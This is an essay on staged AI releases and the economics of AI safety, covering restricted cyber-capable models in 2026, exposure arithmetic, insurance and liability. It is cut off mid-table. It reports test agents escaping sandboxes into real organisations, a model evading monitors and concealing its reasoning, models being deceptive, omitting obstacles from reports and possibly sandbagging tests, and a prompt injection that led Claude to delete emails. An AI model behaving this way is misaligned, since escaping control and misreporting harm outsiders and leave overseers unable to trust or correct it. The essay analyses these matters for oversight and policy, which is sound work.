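OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it, was an early attempt to give access to an AI model in stages. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, which had about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

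OpenAI then released larger versions, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, and meanwhile shared the bigger models with outside researchers. It released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

During the delay, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Most of the gain had therefore come with the 774-million version, released in August, which made releasing the full model look less dangerous. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. It reported no strong evidence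 of misuse.

But in August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November, OpenAI was withholding the model when anyone could download the students' copy. OpenAI's own releases were also irreversible, because it could not take back files that people had copied.

People still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was sensible. In a 2025 post about its approach to safety, OpenAI presented the release as an example of caution out of proportion to a model's apparent power. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the objections of Miles Brundage, the former policy lead. He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps was consistent with the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends, and that the new account pushed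 the company towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The two sides disagree about whether to release a model by default when its danger is uncertain. A precaution can be right even when the danger turns out to be small, and OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 that nothing bad would happen with GPT-2.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 developers began to restrict access to models again, mainly because the models had become so good at finding security flaws in software. The same skill helps attackers exploit flaws and defenders fix them, so developers gave defenders access first.

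| Model | First stage | First outside users | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 11 partner organisations and over 40 others | 9 June, with a newer model of the same class |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Paying customers, within days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None | Cancelled in late September |
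| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted cyber defenders | 13 October |

Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, such as Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations.

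The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than $100 million. Paying customers bring in an average of $6.80 in revenue per dollar of compute, and at that rate the credits would use about $15 million of compute. Lost sales may have cost more. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $127 million a day, so if a general release on 7 April would have raised revenue by 1 percent, waiting nine weeks cost about $80 million. But Anthropic was already short of compute that spring and might not have been able to serve many more customers.

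Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous output, which it planned to try first on a less capable model. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, but set no date for the release and no score that the safeguards had to reach.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The speed is less surprising given that Fable 5 passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could therefore give the public the model's other abilities while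 restricting access to the dangerous ones, as long as the system correctly identifies dangerous questions.

**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's gate affected development as well as release. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

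On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and gave figures for the safeguards it believed justified a release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Because 8.5 percent of the tricks still worked on Astra, OpenAI needed other safeguards in addition to refusals.

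Two days later it released Astra to organisations in the Daybreak programme and promised access for paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. Its two safety documents for the launch mention no credits or donations, but its caution had other drawbacks. The release slipped by several weeks, and subscribers who were used to getting new models on the first day complained so loudly that chief executive Sam Altman apologised, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported. OpenAI also now monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for customers, at "significant compute cost" according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate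 work.

Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning before answering. This was an important step backward, because developers monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a task without being noticed, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. OpenAI published this finding and released the model anyway, so it evidently did not consider the decline a reason to withhold it.

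OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. The model was better than its predecessor in some ways, including being less lazy, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also been more deceptive in internal tests. Jain acknowledged "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

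The best evidence from 2026 that a developer's gate can reject a product is OpenAI's decision to scrap a finished model shortly before its developer conference. Customers waited about seven weeks for the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Problems with honest reporting were one of the two reasons OpenAI had stopped GPT-6.1, which GPT-6.2 replaced. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but Jain described the bar in words rather than numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 cleared it or OpenAI lowered it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz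 suspects that it sensed this during some tests of dangerous biological knowledge and did worse than it could have, whether or not by conscious choice. If he is right, those tests could not do their job, because a model can pass them by not showing the dangerous abilities it has.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for selected cybersecurity partners, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The partners received a version without the usual limits on cybersecurity work. Google's Fairwind programme vets each organisation, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among those the programme favours.

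Google did not announce a fund like Anthropic's with the launch, although its security company Wiz was using Argon to scan critical public infrastructure for free. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google was still adjusting the safeguards in response to early testers and taking part in a voluntary US government process for testing models before release. It gave no date for the next stage.

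In the next stage, 13 days later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The delay can't have cost Google much more than two weeks of sales, but it also gave defenders little time. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, but did not say whether anyone had fixed it. A hospital may well take more than 13 days to install a repair. Google was apparently waiting for its own safeguards to be ready, and does not seem to have made the release depend on how much defenders had repaired.

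By autumn all three companies had also made part of the restriction permanent, so that access to the most dangerous abilities depends on who the user is. Since 6 October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. OpenAI reserves GPT-6.2 Astra's most permissive settings for a small, separately approved group. Restricting access by user removes much of the commercial pressure to loosen the restriction, because the developer can still sell the rest of the model. The approach depends heavily on vetting and on the safeguards that keep ordinary users from the restricted abilities.

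### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind, in September 2023. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the policy's central idea as a promise to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that was too risky until adequate safeguards were in place. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Other developers then adopted similar policies, and all of them were voluntary.

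In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to hold back even if other developers did not. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safety work. It still expects to delay development if it is leading the race and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

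Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone in those circumstances. Anthropic also said that its tests often neither showed that a model was dangerous nor ruled it out, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments.

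The argument about competition has some force. Once two students had copied GPT-2, for example, OpenAI gained little by holding it back. A delay helps only until somebody else releases an equally dangerous model, but the developer bears the cost for as long as it waits.

Critics reply that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Every developer can point to a less careful rival, and if each one waives its gate for that reason, none of the gates will stop anything. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never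 set off an alarm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the company might already have abandoned one of its earliest promises, and a critic who believes that would see the 2026 revision as part of a pattern.

Anthropic has held back since the revision. It restricted Mythos Preview less than two months later, though no promise required it to, and it has also delayed training for six weeks (discussed in a later section). But the restricted releases of 2026 lasted between a few days and nine weeks, and each developer could sell most of its model's abilities soon afterwards. These releases are weak evidence of what a developer would do if it had to keep a profitable model off the market for a year while a competitor sold one.

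Like the manager with the $10 million project, Anthropic benefits from being able to decide later. A company that has not promised to stop can look at the evidence, and at its competitors, when the time comes. But a customer, a regulator or a rival deciding whether to show restraint needs to know in advance what Anthropic will do, and they can learn less about that from the revised policy than from the original.

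## Keeping the worst case inside the limit

Releasing a system in stages limits harm only if the developer also controls how much damage the system can do during each stage. That damage depends on the system's exposure, meaning the people, systems and money that a failure could reach. A company that has set a loss ceiling can estimate the exposure before a trial starts and shrink the trial until the estimated loss fits under the ceiling.

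### The arithmetic of exposure

Consider a trial in which 1,000 customers let an agent act on their accounts. The agent takes 20 actions a day for each customer, 0.1 percent of the actions go wrong, and each fault costs $500. The company takes three days to notice the problem and switch the agents off. The expected loss is:

1,000 × 20 × 0.001 × $500 × 3 = $30,000

With a million users, the expected loss is $30 million, even though the agent is as reliable as before. The company can change the other numbers too.

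| Version of the trial | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 users, stopped after three days | $30,000 |
| The same, with 100 users | $3,000 |
| The same, but staff recover 80 percent of the money | $6,000 |
| The same, but stopped after 30 minutes | About $210 |
| The same, but nobody notices for 12 weeks | $840,000 |
| A million users, stopped after 30 minutes | About $208,000 |

Faster detection helps most in this example. The last two rows also show that a trial needs an end date to limit the loss when nobody is watching closely enough.

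Permissions determine which faults are possible. An agent that can draft a payment but not send it cannot lose the money by itself, and capping the size of each payment limits how much each mistake can cost.

Some faults cost little money but cannot be undone. The New Republic reported that Meta's Muse agent accepted a low offer for something a user was selling online, then gave the buyer the user's home address without telling him. Even if the user can cancel the sale, the buyer will still know where he lives.

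Separating the agent from outside systems limits who can be harmed. If the agent can reach only a copy of the company's records, its mistakes cannot affect suppliers or other people outside the company.

All these limits make a trial less informative. If customers must approve every action, the company will learn little about how the agent behaves when nobody checks it. Customers who approve 20 actions a day may also soon stop reading what they approve. A sensible company therefore loosens one limit at a time, so it can tell which change caused any new problem.

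### Correlated faults and very large ones

The $30,000 is an average, based on about 60 expected faults in three days. If the faults are independent of each other, the company will usually see between 45 and 75 of them and lose between about $22,000 and $38,000.

Agents that run on the same model can also fail together. If the agent normally makes no mistakes, but about once in eight years a bad update makes every action go wrong until the company notices three days later, the long-run fault rate is still 0.1 percent. But that update would cost 1,000 users $30 million, as much as a million users would lose to independent faults. A 12-week trial would have about a 97 percent chance of recording no faults.

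A single fault can also be very expensive. If one fault in 100,000 exposes medical records and does $200 million of harm, the average cost of a fault rises by $2,000, from $500 to $2,500. The expected loss over three days is then $150,000. The agents would cause about 1,680 faults in 12 weeks, with a 98 percent chance that none was the expensive kind. In that case, the average cost calculated from the company's records would be $500, a fifth of the true figure.

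The company has to calculate the worst case from the limits it enforces, not the averages it observes. An agent that can move at most $500 per action and take 20 actions a day can lose $10,000 per user per day, or $30 million across 1,000 users in three days. A shared limit of $80,000 a day on all the agents' payments would cap improper payments over three days at $240,000, which fits within the $250,000 that the insurer in the earlier example set aside for repairs. No such limit works for medical records, so the safest course is to give the agent no access to them.

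### Anthropic's browser pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 Max plan subscribers a trial of a browser extension that lets its Claude model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email led Claude to delete a user's messages.

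Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes several limits besides the number of users. Anthropic looked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services, which reduced the agent's access to money.

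Anthropic ran 123 tests covering 29 kinds of attack. The new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6 percent to 11.2 percent. These tests used a mode in which Claude acted without asking for most approvals, so the default settings gave users more protection than the tested mode. On four browser-specific types of attack, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7 percent to zero.

Willison called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such a tool without complete protection. The risk to users also depends on how often they encounter attacks, which Anthropic's tests could not measure. If 1,000 users took 20 actions a day and one action in 10,000 encountered an attack, an attack would succeed about once every four or five days. With a million users, about 224 attacks would succeed every day. The real increase would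 probably be larger, because a popular tool gives attackers more reason to target it. Anthropic's trial with 1,000 users was therefore well justified, as was Willison's objection to a general release.

Anthropic said it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before it widened access, but did not name a figure. In November 2025 it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then, about 1 percent of attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against its new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* described that rate as still a "meaningful risk".

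In 2026 Anthropic released the extension on all its paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the original evaluation still succeeded against the newest models, so the company replaced it with a harder one that used attacks from professional testers. With all safeguards on, the attack success rate was zero for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and 0.3 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

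On the harder evaluation, Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 had an attack success rate of 16.7 percent. The two evaluations differ in several ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the earlier 1 percent was clearly a poor guide to stronger attacks. The 0.3 percent could look just as optimistic in a year.

Anthropic loosened a second limit in the same release. Claude now approves actions it judges safe, and a separate classifier blocks those that do not match the user's request. Users can turn this off. Because the company widened access and reduced human checking at the same time, it will find it harder to trace any new problem to either change.

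### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

AI developers measure how well their models can break into computers by letting them attack simulated ones. They often run these tests without the safeguards used in the public product, to see what the model can do. They rely on separation from the internet to protect outsiders. If that separation holds, the expected loss to outsiders is zero, however dangerous the model is.

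In 2026 the separation failed at four leading developers, whose models reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of real organisations. The table combines the developers' accounts with the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | Outside organisations entered | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and four other services | 21 July |
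| Anthropic | Three | 30 July |
| Meta | One | 5 August |
| Google | Three | 18 September |

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google then disclosed their own cases within two months. Google's incidents happened in May, and the company disclosed them only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

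Anthropic looked for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had put online ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour.

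Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing all six. A sample that size is enough to judge whether an agent settles most claims correctly, but it will usually miss faults this rare.

The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July because nobody had looked. It began searching on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. An exposure estimate that assumed a three-day detection time would have been too low by a factor of about 30.

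OpenAI had a warning in late May, when it saw models escaping their test environment, but it let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Detection time should therefore include the time it takes somebody to stop the system.

The incidents at the four companies were also not fully independent, because Irregular was involved in the tests at both Anthropic and Meta. Developers that share a contractor can be affected by the same mistake.

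Since January, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. These deadlines can speed up disclosure but do little about incidents the developer has not yet discovered.

### What the incidents cost

OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating the Hugging Face incident, using its own models to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts valued the chip time at $4 million to $15 million, Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. She added that OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget instead of spending extra money.

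The delays to research probably cost more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards required "substantial engineering work" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. Many other research jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

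OpenAI did not give a figure, but a rough estimate is possible. At $50 billion a year, it spends about $1.9 billion on compute in two weeks. If research takes half of that, as it did in 2025, and the pause left a tenth of the research compute idle, the lost chip time was worth nearly $100 million. The real cost could be much lower, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and could have given idle chips to other work. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out engineers' time and any sales lost to delayed releases.

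Some of the cost, such as monitoring, is permanent. OpenAI now uses automated monitors on all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and it puts the overhead at about 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. In the 1,000-user example, stopping the agents after an hour instead of three days would cut the expected loss from $30,000 to about $420.

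The known harm to outsiders was small by comparison. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called the economic damage from the OpenAI incident minimal, but warned that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents cannot confirm this forecast, which comes from a chief executive who was arguing for slower development, but they do show that the probability of an escape was well above zero. The damage from another escape would depend largely on how capable the model is, so the small damage in 2026 is a poor estimate of it.

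### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, accusing it of developing AI agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

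International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The state also cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and not all were attacks on outsiders.

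California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends mostly on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on compute in five minutes. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who had relied on a misleading statement, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each entity. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to the company's practices, which could slow research much as the July pause did.

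Bonta argues that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. If he can prove it, the May warning will matter, because a company finds it harder to call an accident unforeseeable after seeing a smaller version of it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The other developers' disclosures support the factual part of that reply, but they do not show that OpenAI took enough care, since a whole industry can be careless. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

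Other states are also pursuing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 that has demanded more information about the breach. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

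### Who pays for losses above the limit

If a trial with a $1 million ceiling does $200 million of harm, contracts, liability law and insurance determine who pays the rest.

**Contracts.** A contract can divide the loss between the company that uses an agent and the company that supplies it. Suppliers often limit their liability to the fees they have received. If the insurer in the earlier example had paid $400,000 for model use under such a contract, it could recover at most that much of the $200 million. The people whose records leaked never signed the contract, so they could sue either company.

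**Liability law.** Outsiders who sue usually have to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under product liability law, they may instead be able to show that the product was defective, often without proving carelessness. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Florida used both theories, along with a claim of deceptive trade practices, when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users. Forlini notes that a person who breaks into a company's systems commits a felony, but that the law is unclear on whether an autonomous agent counts as an extension of the company that built it.

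Until recently, many businesses could assume that their ordinary insurance covered AI failures because nothing in it excluded them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an exclusion for any claim attributable to anyone's use, deployment or development of AI.

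The standard definition of generative AI covers any model that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so it would probably include most agents. Policyholders may be able to use this breadth against insurers, because courts tend to read ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour. By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusion forms, a lawyer told Insurance Journal in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

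Correlated faults give insurers a sound reason to be cautious. An insurer can cover 1,000 businesses against fire because they will not all burn down in the same week. If all 1,000 use the same model, one bad update could produce 1,000 claims.

In 2026, victims of break-ins by AI agents were better insured than the companies operating the agents. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy pays for unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible, and that insurers have not widely added AI exclusions to such policies. The operator's own cyber policy may not cover attacks on others. Its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a claim that the operator did something wrong. If nobody can identify a human mistake, the victim may have trouble recovering losses from either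 the operator or its insurer.

Some insurers have started to sell cover designed for agents. Cowbell will offer a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy can cover agents that exceed their authority, misdirected payments and runaway usage charges. A business that started a trial in 2026 could not have bought this policy, and would have needed to check its existing policies for new exclusions at each renewal.

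Every insurance policy has a maximum payout, and a company can pay damages only out of what it owns. Amodei fears that a group of agents could cause several hundred billion dollars of damage. If one of Anthropic's models did so, the company's $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would not cover it, and the victims would bear much of the loss whatever a court ordered.

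## When a return-on-investment case can settle safety spending

A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has less financial reason to prevent a disaster than the people the disaster would hurt. The company still has commercial reasons to pay for safety research, and sometimes these are enough to justify the spending on their own.

### The business case

Safety research can pay for itself by preventing incidents. On the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face break-in wasted nearly $100 million of chip time. A $10 million measure with a one-in-five chance of preventing the break-in would have saved about $20 million on average, a return on investment of about 100 percent, without counting the California lawsuit.

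An incident can also hurt developers that were not involved. Anthropic warns investors that a serious accident with any developer's frontier AI (the most advanced models) could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Every developer therefore gains from its rivals' safety research and may be tempted to let them pay for it.

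Safety can attract customers too. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. If 1 percent of that revenue came from customers who chose Anthropic for its reputation for safety, they would bring in about $670 million a year, including $74 million in profit. The hypothetical $50 million safety team would then pay for itself even if it prevented no accidents. Nobody knows the true percentage, but the team would break even at about 0.7 percent.

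However, customers can only reward safety they can observe. An insurer can check how often a claims agent pays the wrong person but not whether the model conceals its aims, so its business gives the developer little reason to study concealment.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds recruitment to the case. A developer publishes its safety methods, which other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

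This is one chief executive's account of his own hiring, but some outside evidence supports it. Other developers adopted policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after 2023. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to hold back regardless of what competitors do suggests pressure in the opposite direction, and Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also says the strategy works best for the leading company, although being ahead speeds up the whole field.

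Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. It would not have had to do so if safety were always profitable. In one case, Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that Anthropic warns the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases.

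### Who pays for safety when everyone wants profit

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. The paper considers one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that use it in their products. For example, if a travel agency's customer-service chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's.

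The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much training to add using its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy assumes that more training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. An agency's cost per unit of output is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident penalty, and β is how quickly training reduces that penalty. The agency collects k training examples and the provider collects n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples because they fit the agency's work less closely.

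Each agency adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. If an example costs λ, and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its unit cost, it stops when:

k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1, ρ is 0.5, an example costs $10 and bA is $90 million. The agency wants the equivalent of 3,000 of its own examples, which would cost $30,000 and leave $30,000 of expected accident losses. If the provider collects 250,000 general examples, they are equivalent to 500 of the agency's own (the square root of 250,000), so the agency collects only 2,500 itself.

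The provider's work therefore saves the agency $5,000 without making its chatbot any safer. In this model, the provider's spending improves the final product only if the provider does so much that the agencies stop adding their own training.

With 1,000 agencies, those 250,000 examples cost the provider $2.5 million and save the agencies $5 million, which is the best result for the industry. But if the provider could recover only half of the savings through its fees, it would receive $2.5 million and make no profit. Its profit is highest at 62,500 examples, which cost $625,000 and bring in $1.25 million, so it collects a quarter of the number that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by paying jointly for more, but each negotiates alone.

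The agencies usually spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win customers from the others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. Competition does not always increase safety spending, though, because it also reduces the profits that safety would protect.

Tsoy finds that fines raise investment, as does a legal minimum standard stricter than what the market would choose. If the fines are too high or the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), weak regulation could make products less safe, but this effect does not appear in Tsoy's model.

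These results apply to ordinary errors, such as bad advice and toxic language, because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The main welfare measure also leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. The model has only one provider, so it cannot test Amodei's race to the top, which depends on competition among developers. However, the model supports a business case for safety where customers notice the harm and blame the company that sold them the product. Agencies then pay for safety out of self-interest, though the provider still does too little.

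### What the calculation leaves out

The earlier ROI of 100 percent for a $50 million safety team depends on the company bearing the whole cost of a $10 billion accident. If outsiders would bear 70 percent of it, the company's expected saving falls from $100 million to $30 million and its ROI falls to −40 percent. The team would prevent just as much harm, but a finance department that counts only the company's money would close it.

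Published research also creates a positive externality. If Anthropic's interpretability team finds a way to detect dangerous aims and publishes it, competitors can use the method for free. Amodei regards this as a reason to do the research, whereas a conventional ROI calculation would include the cost but not the competitors' gain.

The accounts show a safety team's cost every quarter, and the revenue from releasing a model early, but never the accidents the team prevented.

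Some effects that a return-on-investment case leaves out weigh against safety spending. A delayed release can deprive hospitals or programmers of a useful tool, and that loss also falls outside the company. Some safety research, such as work on training models to follow instructions, makes the models more commercially useful, so it may speed up the development it was meant to make safer.

For research aimed at large accidents, however, the effects that ROI leaves out are mostly benefits. A positive ROI is therefore usually a good enough reason to fund such research, because including those effects would only strengthen the case, but a negative ROI does not show that the research is a waste of money.

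### The Ford memo

Even a calculation that includes harm to outsiders has to assign a monetary value to injuries and deaths, which have no market price. The best-known example of such a calculation is a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, about a change to vehicle fuel systems that would reduce fires after crashes.

| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
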